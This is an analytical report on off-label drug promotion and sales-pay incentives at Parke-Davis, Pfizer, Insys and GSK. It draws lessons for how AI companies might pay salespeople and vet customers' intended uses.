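Drug companies employ medical liaisons, who are supposed to be scientific experts rather than salespeople. David Franklin took such a job at Parke-Davis in 1996 and later testified that it was "99 percent focused on off-label promotion". At a training session, he said, two company lawyers explained the FDA's rules on video, then switched the camera off and told the liaisons that their job was to sell and that they should just be careful how they did it. Another employee handed out notepads printed with "Your Honor, I plead", to remind staff not to leave a paper trail.

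Franklin left after four months, sued, and eventually received $24.6 million, so he had a reason to dramatize his story. But he had recorded his phone messages, and in one a colleague told all the liaisons to sell Neurontin for pain and "everything that we can talk about". Warner-Lambert later pleaded guilty, and Saris accepted Franklin's account.

Some of the people at Parke-Davis who should have acted as a check helped sell the drug, whereas the lawyers and auditors at Wells Fargo took no part in the misconduct but failed to stop it. At an AI company, solutions engineers are in a similar position to those Parke-Davis staff because they answer customers' technical questions during a sale. A buyer is likely to trust them more than the salesperson, but they can't be relied on as a safeguard if their pay depends on the deal.

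The company also controlled much of the evidence. It planned to publish its trials of Neurontin for bipolar disorder only if the results were good. In one of these trials, patients on a placebo did better than those on Neurontin, which the company knew by July 1998. Saris found that the company fraudulently marketed the drug for bipolar disorder from that month until the end of 2004.

One of the buyers that Neurontin's maker deceived was Kaiser, an insurer and hospital group with 8.6 million members. Kaiser's own pharmacists reviewed the published research on each drug and asked manufacturers for anything unpublished. Kaiser still dropped its last restrictions on Neurontin in Southern California in 1999, and spent about $200 million on the drug in all. A jury awarded it $47 million, tripled by law, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the verdict in 2013. Expertise therefore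 protects a buyer less when the seller holds the test results and the buyer can't easily run its own tests. Companies choosing an AI model can test it more easily.

The case also shows how hard it can be to tell a useful off-label treatment from a useless one. The FDA approved Neurontin for pain after shingles in 2002, so some patients had benefited from that use before it was approved. Steinman and colleagues wrote in 2007 that controlled trials had found the drug effective for nerve pain and for preventing migraine. Three years later, after a court trial that brought unpublished studies to light, Saris found little or no sound evidence for it as a general treatment for either. A representative in 1998 could have quoted the published research accurately and still misled a doctor. Caronia's defence of truthful speech is weakest when the company has decided which results become public.

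In May 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to pay a $240 million criminal fine and $190 million to settle civil claims. The $430 million total was less than three months of Neurontin sales at the 2003 rate. Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues concluded in *False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use* that the case had failed to deter doctors from prescribing Neurontin off-label.

### Bextra

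The FDA had not ruled on most of the uses the company was promoting for Neurontin, but it had reviewed and rejected the use promoted for Bextra, a painkiller. In November 2001 it approved Bextra for arthritis at 10 milligrams and for menstrual pain at 20 milligrams. It refused to approve the drug for acute pain, including pain after surgery, because a trial in heart-bypass patients had found too many heart attacks and similar events among those taking it.

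Pfizer's staff sold Bextra for surgical pain, a use the FDA had refused to approve. The most detailed account concerns Mary Holloway, a regional manager with about 100 sales staff. According to the prosecutors' statement in Fierce Biotech's *Pharmaceutical Company Manager Sentenced for Off-Label Marketing*, she knew of the FDA's concerns and still had her staff sell the drug for uses the agency had refused. She trained them to obtain protocols, the standing instructions that a doctor or hospital follows for every patient having a given operation. A protocol is worth far more to a sales representative than one prescription because it keeps generating prescriptions.

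The criminal charges, which CBS News' *Document Shows Rogue Bextra Operation Inside Pfizer* summarises, allege that Holloway also forwarded the FDA's letter to other managers and asked them not to show it to the representatives. A representative who had never seen the letter could tell surgeons that Bextra was safe and believe it. Companies are allowed to answer doctors' questions, and the charges allege that Holloway used this rule to sell by having staff send medical letters to doctors who preferred a rival drug, as if those doctors had written in with a question.

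The evidence on call lists is thinner. Life Extension Magazine, which a supplement seller owns, reports that managers across the country targeted anaesthetists, oral surgeons, foot surgeons and orthopaedic surgeons. ABC News' *Pfizer fined $2.3 billion for illegal marketing in off-label drug case* describes a representative who was told to give 20-milligram samples to rheumatologists and orthopaedic specialists. The only approved use at that dose was menstrual pain, which these doctors do not normally treat. Someone outside the sales department could have caught both practices by comparing the list of doctors with the drug's label.

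Some rewards were tied directly to off-label sales. According to CBS News' *Pfizer's West Side Story*, a district manager in South Florida gave "Ace Points" to representatives who got Bextra into surgical protocols. One email awarded 5,000 points, worth about $50. The sum is much too small to explain the misconduct, but the award showed the whole team what the manager wanted. A whistleblower's complaint from the same district alleges that representatives handed out journal articles with the first page folded to the back, because that page listed what the FDA had and had not approved.

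Pfizer's medical staff do not seem to have restrained the sales force. CBS News' *Pfizer Exec* reports that Holloway, in her plea for a lighter sentence, said two superiors had praised her presentation about surgical use and one of the company's medical directors had called her "awesome". Her lawyer argued that staff across the country collected such protocols as part of Pfizer's culture. Holloway had an incentive to make this case, but the similar allegations from Florida support her. She received a $75,000 fine and two years' probation.

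Pfizer took Bextra off the market in April 2005. In 2009 it agreed to pay $2.3 billion over Bextra and other drugs, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*. A subsidiary pleaded guilty over Bextra, and Pfizer admitted some improper promotion of Bextra and the antibiotic Zyvox but denied the other allegations. Pfizer put the civil payments for Bextra at about $503 million. Adding the criminal penalty brings the total for that drug to $1.8 billion. Bextra's 2004 sales were $1.3 billion, according to PsychiatryOnline, so the punishment was far heavier relative to sales than the one for Neurontin.

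### Offending again under an integrity agreement

When Pfizer settled the Neurontin case in May 2004, it also signed a corporate integrity agreement, a multi-year compliance contract between a healthcare company and the government. The agreement was supposed to ensure that Pfizer trained and supervised its sales staff and quickly detected and corrected any further off-label marketing.

Pfizer continued to break the same law. Mike Loucks, the acting US Attorney in Massachusetts, said in 2009 that the company had been violating the law in its other operations while it was negotiating the Neurontin settlement with his office. Holloway ran Bextra sales in her region until April 2005, eleven months into the agreement. The 2009 settlement also covered alleged off-label promotion of Lyrica, a successor to Neurontin. The FDA first approved Lyrica at the end of December 2004, so almost all of that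 promotion, if it happened, took place under the agreement. Pfizer denied the Lyrica allegation, but its admission about Bextra is enough to show that, from the start, the agreement did not prevent misconduct.

It may still have prevented some. Nobody knows what Pfizer's staff would have done without it, and a large company needs time to retrain thousands of representatives. When Holloway heard in September 2004 that three of her representatives had deleted information from their computers, she reported it to her superior. Her lawyer thought her report probably led to the government's investigation.

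The government responded with another agreement. FDAnews' *Pfizer to Pay $2.3 Billion, Undergo Annual Reviews for Off-Label Promotion* (2009) reports that it ran for five years with annual reviews. Senior executives and directors also had to certify each year that the company was complying, which made it harder for them to claim later that they hadn't known. Regulators could have taken the harsher step of prosecuting Pfizer itself, but Loucks worried about the many employees who had done nothing wrong. A government that depended on a few AI suppliers would probably hesitate for similar reasons.

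Repeat offending was common in Britain too. The industry body found 43 companies in breach over off-label promotion between 2003 and 2012. Of these, 19 were in breach more than once, including ten that were in breach at least three times. The charge was between £2,500 and £4,000 for each matter, a trivial amount for a drug company. None of these penalties changed how representatives were paid. GSK went further after its own settlement and stopped paying representatives for individual sales.

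### Hospitals that restricted sales visits

The buyer can also set limits. Between 2006 and 2012, some American teaching hospitals restricted visits from drug representatives. In *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors who faced no restrictions. They used 16 million prescriptions in eight classes of drug to examine how each group's choices changed after the restrictions began.

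Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The restrictions cut this share by 1.67 percentage points, or about 9% of the drug's sales to these doctors. Drugs that nobody was promoting increased their share by 0.84 points, from 14.2%.

Strict rules worked much better than partial ones. Eleven centres limited gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and set out how they would enforce the rules, and prescribing changed significantly at eight of them. Of the eight centres that left out at least one of these measures, only one saw a significant change. A more recent review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, found a similar pattern for painkillers, though from only six results.

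No hospital banned visits by sales representatives, and the most common rule was a ban on meals and small gifts, Larkin told Carnegie Mellon University. Hospitals can monitor meals more easily than what representatives say to doctors. In 2004, France tried to control what representatives said through a charter that required them to give doctors approved information. The French health authority judged the charter ineffective and hard to supervise, according to *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*.

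The hospitals chose whether to adopt a policy, so those that did may have been turning against drug marketing anyway. The comparison with similar doctors reduces this problem but can't remove it. Larkin and colleagues measured which drugs doctors chose, but not whether the prescriptions were off-label or whether patients did better. They found no clear drop in prescribing of promoted antipsychotics, a class that produced several of the largest off-label settlements.

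Restrictions on drug representatives also have drawbacks. Psychiatric News (2017) quotes an editorial by DeJong and Dudley, who warned against cutting off representatives without replacing what they teach doctors about new drugs. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a review of earlier research, found that doctors adopted new medicines more slowly where such restrictions applied. Slower adoption delays the benefits of a better medicine, but it also limits the harm from one that proves unsafe, as Bextra did.

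Companies that buy AI could copy the hospitals cheaply by refusing vendors' hospitality and sending all sales contact through a purchasing team. This would help a hospital or bank that wants to buy sensibly, but it would do nothing about a buyer who intends to misuse the system.

### Whether an AI model has a label

The closest thing a general AI model has to a drug label is its developer's own usage policy, such as Anthropic's, but the two differ in almost every way that matters to a salesperson.

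| | Drug label | AI developer's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The regulator | The seller |
| Evidence for each use | Normally two strict trials | No fixed requirement |
| A use that it doesn't mention | The company may not promote it | The customer may go ahead |
| Whom it mainly restricts | The company | The customer |
| Who can allow an exception | The regulator | The seller |

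A drug representative who promotes a use that isn't on the approved label breaks a rule that her employer can't change. An AI salesperson can recommend any use that her company's policy doesn't forbid, even one that nobody has tested, and she can ask the company for an exception if the policy does forbid it. Ordinary laws against false claims still apply to what she tells the customer.

The law already limits the uses for which some AI products can be sold. The American ban on promoting unapproved uses covers medical devices as well as drugs, as Waxman pointed out, and this can include software sold to diagnose disease. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for systems intended for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants. But under the Act, the provider states what its system is for, partly through its own sales material, and in most cases checks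 its own compliance.

The drug cases are evidence of how sales staff behave once a rule exists, but we can't use them to estimate how often AI sellers break a comparable rule. Even with an outside regulator, published limits and the threat of prosecution, companies kept paying staff for off-label sales, and most of the persuasion took place in private conversations that only insiders could report. AI sellers face weaker limits. They may also attract fewer whistleblowers, because the False Claims Act offers rewards only where the government has paid. Doctors were also an imperfect check on drug sales, since they had to sign every prescription and could refuse, but many AI sales have no independent professional in that position.

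An AI company could make up for part of this by writing a label for each contract. The customer would state the intended use, someone outside the sales team would approve it, and the salesperson would earn nothing on use beyond what was approved, much as Wright described for risky prescribers. An AI company could do this more easily than a drug maker because it can often see how customers use its product, unless it has agreed to turn off monitoring, while a drug maker has to guess from prescriptions.

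## Insys: a restricted opioid sold past its safeguards

When drug companies promoted Neurontin and Bextra for unapproved uses, the doctor was often the only person who could stop a sale. Subsys, a fentanyl spray made by Insys Therapeutics, had two more safeguards. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in an access programme, and an insurer normally had to agree to pay. Insys got past both, and in May 2019 a jury convicted its founder, John Kapoor, and four other executives of racketeering conspiracy.

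The fullest account is the First Circuit's ruling on the Insys defendants' appeal, *United States v. Simon* (2021). Appeal judges have to read the evidence in the way that best supports the jury's verdict, so they gave the defence's version little weight.

### The access programme

Fentanyl can stop a person's breathing at doses measured in millionths of a gram. People who take opioids every day build up some tolerance to this effect. In January 2012 the FDA approved the fentanyl spray Subsys only for adults with cancer who already took opioids around the clock and still had short spikes of severe pain, called breakthrough pain. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* (2024) defines tolerant patients as those who have taken at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer.

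The FDA already knew that education and warnings were not enough. Two earlier fentanyl medicines, Actiq and Fentora, had safety programmes that relied on them. Doctors still prescribed the medicines to people without opioid tolerance, and the agency received reports of deaths among patients treated for migraine and back pain (FDA, 2018). In December 2011 it approved a stricter programme for all fast-acting fentanyl medicines.

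The manufacturers ran this programme through a consortium that included Insys, and presumably paid for it. They had to certify prescribers and pharmacies and make sure that distributors supplied only certified pharmacies. Each patient signed an agreement with the prescriber about the risks.

These rules controlled who could handle the drug, but the programme relied on the doctor to judge whether a patient was opioid tolerant. At first the doctor had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". The manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgement, and the FDA changed the statement to say that the doctor understood the definition of tolerance. A doctor could truthfully sign the new statement for a patient who had never taken an opioid. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019), a study of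 4,877 pages of FDA documents, describes the change in wording.

### The insurers' approval

Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers provided the other safeguard. They paid for the drug, so they had their own reason to refuse coverage. Subsys was expensive, and doctors could prescribe much cheaper generic fentanyl instead, as the First Circuit noted in an earlier case about a prescriber. Before paying, insurers required a current cancer diagnosis, breakthrough pain and earlier treatment with other opioids. The patient also had to have tried a generic fentanyl product and found it ineffective or hard to take.

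Insurers relied on the prescriber's office for this information. When Insys launched Subsys, an outside firm handled the requests, and insurers approved only 30% to 35% of them.

Some patients could still get Subsys when their insurer refused to pay for it. Insys gave patients switching from a rival product vouchers for free Subsys for as long as they needed it or until their insurance covered it. An AI company would have a similar gap if it gave customers free trial access before its reviewers had checked them.

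### Pay that rose with the dose

Insys paid its sales representatives a percentage of what it earned from each prescription. The rates varied, but at one time they were 10% for doses of 100 to 800 micrograms and 12% or 12.5% for doses of 1,200 to 1,600 micrograms, according to *United States v. Gurry* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2019). Higher doses also cost more. In 2013 the price of the highest strength was at least five times that of the lowest, according to *Insys Litigation Documents* (UCSF Industry Documents Library, 2023).

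Suppose Insys earned $1,000 from a prescription at the lowest dose and paid the sales representative $100. If revenue rose in line with price, the same prescription at the highest dose would earn Insys at least $5,000 and the representative at least $600. She could also expect more refills, because patients who started on low doses were more likely to stop taking the drug.

According to the label, doctors were supposed to start every patient at 100 micrograms, but Insys trained its representatives to tell them that 100 and 200 micrograms did not work. A prescription for either dose set off an alert, even when the doctor was following the label, and the representative had 24 hours to explain to headquarters why the doctor had prescribed that dose and how the doctor planned to raise it.

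Insys could see every prescription because it bought daily data from the access programme, which was a safety programme. Its managers used the data to find doctors who were prescribing carefully.

### How the reimbursement unit misled insurers

In October 2012 Insys set up a unit to request insurers' approval on behalf of prescribers. In a pilot, the approval rate rose to between 65% and 70%, and Kapoor pressed for at least 90%. Some of the increase was probably legitimate, since a busy clinic can lose a valid claim by leaving out a detail. But the unit's staff also deceived insurers by implying that they were calling from the doctor's office, presenting past cancer as current, and claiming that treatments had failed when patients had never tried them. When an insurer asked about breakthrough cancer pain, they gave a rehearsed answer that made other kinds of pain sound like it.

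The staff usually earned a low hourly wage, plus a bonus if they met a weekly target. Sales representatives also had a stake in the approvals, and many spent at least a day a week in a doctor's office, going through patient files and filling in forms. Insys also placed its own employees in the offices of high-volume prescribers to process requests. According to the Department of Justice, the national sales director, Richard Simon, ordered reports that let sales managers track the unit's progress in getting insurers to pay.

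The unit recorded which diagnoses each insurer had accepted and listed them on its request form. Once representatives heard that the phrase "history of cancer" helped, it began to appear on more forms.

The insurers' check was better designed than the access programme in one respect, because an insurer lost money on every prescription it wrongly approved. But the check relied on answers to insurers' questions, and Insys employees came to supply most of them. Insurers could probably have caught some of the false answers by checking their own payment records, since similar records later showed how many patients lacked opioid tolerance.

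### What the programme's overseers knew

For the first few years, the FDA and the manufacturers judged the access programme mainly by surveys of what people knew. They agreed that 65% correct answers would show adequate understanding, but set no numerical target for reducing harm. After a year, 87% of surveyed prescribers knew that patients without opioid tolerance must not take these drugs. But only about 6% of the prescribers invited over the years took part before the surveys closed, and a doctor who knows the rule may still break it.

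The FDA asked for evidence of what doctors were actually doing in August 2015, more than three years after the programme began.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | The FDA asks the manufacturers to track prescriptions to patients without tolerance |
| August 2015 | The FDA asks for an analysis of insurance claims |
| December 2015 | The manufacturers report that 51% of patients lacked tolerance |
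| November 2016 | The FDA asks for a more detailed analysis |
| December 2016 | The next report, with a supplement, puts the share at 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product |
| December 2017 | The FDA concludes that the programme is not meeting its overall goal |
| December 2020 | The FDA approves stricter rules |

The 51% is 12,916 of 25,322 patients. The analysis counted patients as lacking tolerance if their claims included no suitable opioid prescription covering the week before. This would include patients who had paid cash for their other opioids, so the true share may be lower. The FDA asked the manufacturers to check the method. Even if the method misclassified half of these patients, about a quarter of all patients would still have been at risk.

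The manufacturers were also responsible for investigating and removing prescribers who broke the rules, although those prescribers were their customers. From the second annual report onwards, they reported that their compliance system had found no prescriptions to patients without opioid tolerance, and that no prescriber had been removed for writing one. They kept reporting this even after their own analysis of claims had found thousands of such patients.

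Rollman and colleagues could not assess each company separately, so their figures do not show how much of this was due to Insys. The problem was certainly wider than Insys. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance*, which covered 153,385 episodes in which patients used fentanyl or other strong opioids, found no evidence of earlier tolerance in more than half of the patients.

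The programme may have had some effect at first. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, found that prescriptions for these fentanyl medicines fell in the programme's first year and then rose almost to their earlier level, according to Psychiatric News' *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (2019). Subsys prescriptions jumped while those for other fentanyl products were falling, as Pink Sheet's *Subsys Makes A Bad Impression On FDA REMS Panel Members* reports. All these products were subject to the same programme, so its weakness can't by itself explain why Subsys grew. Insys's sales methods are a much more likely explanation.

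### Convictions, settlement and a stricter programme

The court sentenced Kapoor to five and a half years in prison. Michael Gurry, who had proposed the reimbursement unit, and Simon each received 33 months. Joseph Rowan, a sales manager, received 27 months, and Sunrise Lee, also a sales manager, received a year and a day. The former chief executive, Michael Babich, and the former head of sales, Alec Burlakoff, had pleaded guilty before the trial.

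In November 2019 the trial judge let the convictions stand but threw out the jury's findings of illegal drug distribution and fraud through bribery against every defendant except Gurry, because she thought the evidence fitted innocence about as well as guilt. The First Circuit restored the findings in August 2021. It also cancelled the orders for restitution and forfeiture, including one for Kapoor to repay $59.8 million, and told the trial court to reconsider them. Kapoor and Lee then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the Department of Justice opposed the request in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2022).

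Insys itself agreed in June 2019 to pay $225 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Insys Therapeutics Agrees to Enter into $225 Million Global Resolution*. This included $195 million to settle civil claims under the False Claims Act, $28 million in forfeiture and a $2 million criminal fine. A subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to five counts of mail fraud, and Insys signed a five-year corporate integrity agreement. The company later went bankrupt, so the government may have collected much less than $225 million. Whistleblowers had brought five lawsuits, the earliest in 2013, and the government joined them in April 2018.

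The FDA's December 2020 rules required prescribers to document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacists to verify it before dispensing the drug. The FDA also required a patient registry to help track overdoses and addiction. By September 2024, fewer than 150 people were still taking any of these medicines, and the manufacturers stopped making them at the end of that month. The FDA had not asked them to stop, according to its *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024). The stricter checks may have deprived some cancer patients of a drug they needed, but the prosecutions and wider caution about opioids could also explain the decline.

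### Whether bribery explains the case

Insys also bribed doctors, and a defender of commissions could reasonably blame the bribes for most of what happened. The company paid prescribers $1,000 to $3,000 per talk about Subsys, often with only the sales representative and a friend or relative in the audience. Kapoor had his staff compare each speaker's fees with the revenue from that speaker's prescriptions, and the company temporarily stopped booking speakers who brought in less than twice their fees. According to figures given at trial, speakers had received just over $550,000 and generated about $4.2 million, or 60% of the company's net revenue.

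One physician's assistant in New Hampshire prescribed no Subsys in its first year on the market. After he became a speaker in 2013, he wrote about 672 prescriptions and received $44,000, or about $65 per prescription. A representative's bonus alone seems unlikely to have caused that increase.

In at least one instance, the chairman ignored a warning from the sales staff. A representative reported that a doctor named Madison ran "a very shady pill mill", a clinic that hands out prescriptions with few questions asked, and raised the concern again months later. Babich testified that Kapoor refused to drop Madison, replying that he "still has a medical license". The representative could presumably have earned a lot from Madison's prescriptions by keeping quiet.

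Commission still helped the scheme work. Representatives earned more when the speakers prescribed more, and they often submitted false attendance lists to the outside firm that checked the events. The reimbursement unit deceived insurers without needing to bribe anyone there, because its own employees got a bonus when an insurer approved a request. But the company's leaders wanted these sales and would probably have found other ways to push for them had they paid only salaries. The case is therefore weak evidence about what commission does in a company that sincerely wants its sellers to refuse bad customers, but much better evidence about which safeguards fail when a seller is determined to get past them.

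### From doses to usage

Commission that rises with the dose resembles usage-based commission for AI, which depends on how much the customer uses after signing. Both reward sellers for encouraging customers to use more, and both give them a reason to treat the heaviest users as the best customers. Insys ranked doctors from 1 to 10 by how much they already prescribed and told its representatives to give the 10s the most attention, although heavy prescribing can also be a sign of a pill mill.

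The comparison with AI sales is limited because a larger dose of fentanyl is more dangerous for the person who takes it, whereas most growth in AI use means that the customer has found more work for the system. A reviewer would need to look for growth that the customer's business doesn't explain, and should not rely on a seller who earns money from that growth to explain it.

Both safeguards at Insys relied on someone's signed or spoken assurance that the patient qualified. This can work if the person giving the assurance stands to lose more by lying than she gains. The fentanyl manufacturers had reported no prescribers removed from the access programme in five years, so a doctor who took speaking fees had little to fear from it.

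An AI customer who signs a statement of intended use is in a similar position to those prescribers, and a salesperson who fills it in for him is doing what the Insys reimbursement staff did. Whoever vets the customer needs some evidence from a source other than the customer or the salesperson. The 2020 fentanyl rules partly provided this by having pharmacists check patients' opioid tolerance, for which they could use state prescription databases and their own records. But the FDA also let pharmacists confirm tolerance by speaking to the prescriber, so the check could still depend on the word of someone who gained from the sale.

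## GSK: a drug company stops paying for individual sales

Insys paid its representatives more when doctors prescribed higher doses. GSK, a much larger British drug company, had already stopped tying its American representatives' bonuses to their individual sales in January 2011, and it later extended the change worldwide. In 2019 it brought individual targets back for some products. Few large companies in a trade with such a record of harmful selling have tried giving up bonuses for individual sales, but GSK did so under legal pressure and measured the results itself.

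### What replaced the targets

GSK first announced the plan in July 2010, in *GlaxoSmithKline to Change Way it Pays U.S. Drug Sales Reps*, promising to base bonuses mainly on service to customers. It ended individual sales goals in January 2011 and introduced a new way of setting bonuses on 1 July 2011. According to GSK's *GlaxoSmithKline Revamps Rep Pay* (2011), representatives still earned a salary and a bonus, but the bonus now depended on their selling competency, customer evaluations and their business unit's results. By 2012 it also depended on their scientific knowledge.

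GSK did not say in its announcements how much each factor counted. The clearest figure is from 2019, when it described its existing pay mix as 75% fixed and 25% variable. By then it described the variable part in terms of a group's sales targets and did not mention customer evaluations, so measures other than sales may have come to matter less. It set these targets at what it called the "rep+2" level, which presumably means everyone under the representative's manager's manager.

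Sharing a target among so many people almost removes the reward for any one sale. Suppose a representative earns $120,000, including $30,000 in variable pay that is proportional to sales, and she increases her own sales by 10%. The group sizes below are assumptions.

| Whose sales set the bonus | Representatives in the group | What she gains |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 1 | $3,000 |
| Her manager's team | 8 | $375 |
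| Eight such teams | 64 | $47 |

The $47 gives her little reason to mislead a doctor, but also little reason to make an extra visit to an honest one. The company has to rely on her salary, her conscience and her manager to keep her working.

GSK's British business dropped sales targets in 2012, Pharmafile reports. In December 2013 GSK (2013) announced that it would drop them everywhere by early 2015 and stop paying doctors to speak about its products by the start of 2016. By April 2015 the programme, called Patient First, covered 150 countries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Glaxo weighs compensation changes for U.S. sales team* (2015).

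### What the 2012 settlement required

In July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion. It had promoted the antidepressant Paxil for children and the antidepressant Wellbutrin for uses such as weight loss, and had failed to report safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia. The total included about $1 billion for the criminal charges and $1.04 billion to settle civil claims over off-label promotion and kickbacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

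The department called pay based on territory sales goals "one of the driving forces behind much of the conduct". That is a prosecutor's opinion, and the announcement gives no evidence for it. Sales pay also can't explain everything in the settlement. Representatives did not decide which Avandia studies the FDA received, and they did not calculate the drug prices that GSK allegedly misreported to the government.

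GSK's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with the HHS Office of Inspector General ran until the end of 2017. It barred GSK from rewarding or disciplining sales representatives or their direct managers based on sales volume in the representative's territory or the manager's district. The ban on discipline matters because fear of dismissal can drive misconduct without any commission, as it did at Wells Fargo.

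The agreement still let GSK pay bonuses for the results of a larger unit, although the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012) lists "abolishment of incentive sales compensation" among its terms. The ban also applied no higher than direct managers, so more senior managers could still have a large stake in sales and pressure the staff below them to sell.

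Several other terms dealt with the weaknesses seen at Parke-Davis and Pfizer. GSK had to review at least once a year which kinds of doctor its representatives visited, and to exclude from bonuses, "where appropriate", any sales that might indicate off-label promotion. Independent staff had to spend whole days with people in the field, watching every meeting with a doctor. But the agreement required only 50 of these days nationwide in the first reporting period and 25 in each later one, and representatives probably behave better than usual when observed.

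The agreement largely exempted people who promoted GSK's drugs under partnership deals but worked for other companies. GSK said it had no practical way to make those companies comply, and promised to send them letters about its standards. AI companies that sell through resellers would have the same gap if they changed only their own staff's pay.

### Recovering executives' bonuses

The agreement also put executives' pay at risk from the 2013 bonus year onwards. This applied to GSK's top management team and senior vice presidents and vice presidents in the United States. If one of them took part in serious misconduct, GSK could recover up to three years of bonuses and share awards. It could do the same if subordinates' serious misconduct was more than an isolated case and the executive knew or should have known about it.

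GSK had to hold back 25% of each top manager's annual bonus, and 10% of the others', for three years. It matched the deferred money dollar for dollar. For a top manager awarded a $1 million bonus, GSK would hold back $250,000 and add $250,000, so it would still hold $500,000 if misconduct emerged. The match let GSK defer a large sum and still offer attractive pay, at the cost of the added money.

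GSK could demand repayment of a bonus for three years after paying it, and could extend this by up to three more years if it suspected misconduct in time. That is a short period for this industry. The illegal Paxil promotion ended in August 2003, and the case settled in July 2012. If GSK had paid a bonus for 2003 early the next year, it could have reclaimed the money under these terms only until early 2007, or early 2010 with the extension. After that it would have needed some other legal claim. By the time GSK pleaded guilty, it could still have reclaimed bonuses only for the last years of the Avandia conduct, which continued until 2007.

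A committee of GSK's own senior executives decided whether to take money back. The board had to approve decisions about the top team, and the committee reported each year to the board and the inspector general. The terms did not require GSK to publish the results, so it is hard to know whether the threat to take money back was credible. Wells Fargo's own pay cuts were tiny until outside authorities acted.

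### Bribery in China

From at least 2010 to June 2013, while GSK's American representatives were moving to the new plan, its sales staff in China bribed doctors. *In the Matter of GlaxoSmithKline plc* (2016), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes gifts, holidays and cash across every region and product line. One representative's work plan proposed paying a doctor 20 yuan a box for prescribing more than 40 boxes a month, a total of at least 800 yuan, or about $130. The money often came through travel agencies. GSK's main Chinese business spent about $225 million on planning and travel services in this period. About 44% of the invoices in a sample were inflated, and 12% were for events that never took place.

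GSK had not yet introduced Patient First in China, so this was not a failure of that program. In 2013 the company's auditors sampled a fifth of the sales team in Guangzhou and found that 41% of those sampled earned more than half their income from commission. The auditors warned that this could tempt staff to inflate sales. GSK was still paying high commissions in China, where its controls were weak, after it had dropped individual targets in the country where prosecutors were investigating it.

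From 2010, headquarters limited speakers' hourly pay, but it had no effective way to check who the speakers were. Auditors reported that same year that many staff in China did not understand new policies on grants and sponsorship, partly because turnover was high. GSK treated the problems its auditors found as isolated cases, much as Wells Fargo did. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that the company's public position in July 2013 was that 99.9% of its employees followed the rules.

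In September 2014 a Chinese court fined GSK 3 billion yuan, about $489 million, and convicted its former country manager and four other executives, according to JD Supra. The SEC imposed a further $20 million penalty in 2016 and listed the end of prescription-based pay among the company's corrective steps. Critics had called the worldwide pay change a ploy to distract from the scandal. eyeforpharma reports that Andrew Witty, then GSK's chief executive, denied any connection.

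Comparing China, where GSK still paid commission, with America, where it had stopped, cannot establish that commission caused the bribery, because the countries differed in much more than pay. The SEC did not find that commission was the cause, and its order mentions similar misconduct in other countries without describing how GSK paid people there. The case does show that reforming pay in America did little for customers elsewhere, which an AI company with sales offices in many countries should bear in mind.

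### Sales, satisfaction and later conduct

GSK's American business was struggling by 2015. The company replaced the head of that business in February, and in April it told sales staff in a memo that a task force was looking for ways to simplify Patient First. Until the review ended, it paid them their target bonuses for part of the year regardless of their results, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. GSK said it remained committed to the model, but the review and the memo's reference to "feedback from the field" suggest that the plan was unpopular or hard to run.

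The sales figures are weak evidence about the effect of the pay change. BioSpace's *GlaxoSmithKline Updates U.S. Sales Incentive Program Amid Layoffs* reports that operating profit fell by 37% over nine months in 2014, and attributes at least part of the fall to price pressure on Advair, GSK's best-selling asthma drug. Gulf Times' *Glaxo’s US sales are flagging amid increased competition* gives a similar explanation for the weak American sales. Sellers on commission could not have stopped insurers from demanding lower prices, though they might have defended Advair harder against its rivals.

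The favourable evidence comes from GSK. In 2013 the company said the American programme had significantly improved customer satisfaction. Scrip's *What Did Changing Sales Rep Compensation Do For GSK?* quotes the company's sales director in France as saying that after a "bumpy road" the new model had worked well for customers and the business. Neither statement includes figures that outsiders could check.

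Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure of safe selling, as British regulators found. In AI sales, customer ratings could even be harmful, because a buyer who wants the monitoring turned off would presumably rate a seller who arranged it above one who refused.

A better measure would be how often representatives broke the rules before and after the change. GSK does not seem to have faced another American off-label case as large as the one it settled in 2012, which is mildly encouraging. But that settlement covered Paxil promotion that began in 1998, so a clean record by 2019 would prove little. GSK was also under federal supervision during those years and had stopped paying doctors to give talks, and either could have improved conduct without any change in bonuses.

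Nobody outside the company seems to have published a proper evaluation of the plan. GSK introduced it in some countries from January 2014 and aimed to cover the rest by early 2015, so a researcher with access to company records could have compared complaints, prescriptions and resignations in countries that changed early with those that changed late. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from this case how much dangerous selling the old targets caused, or how many sales GSK lost by dropping them.

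### The return of individual targets

On 23 May 2019 GSK announced what Reuters' *GSK to change incentives for sales representatives* (2019) called a "cautious return" to performance bonuses. From July, representatives in the United States, Britain and Canada who sold specialty medicines, including cancer and HIV drugs, would again have individual sales targets. Representatives for vaccines and ordinary primary-care medicines would still share a target, but with a smaller group.

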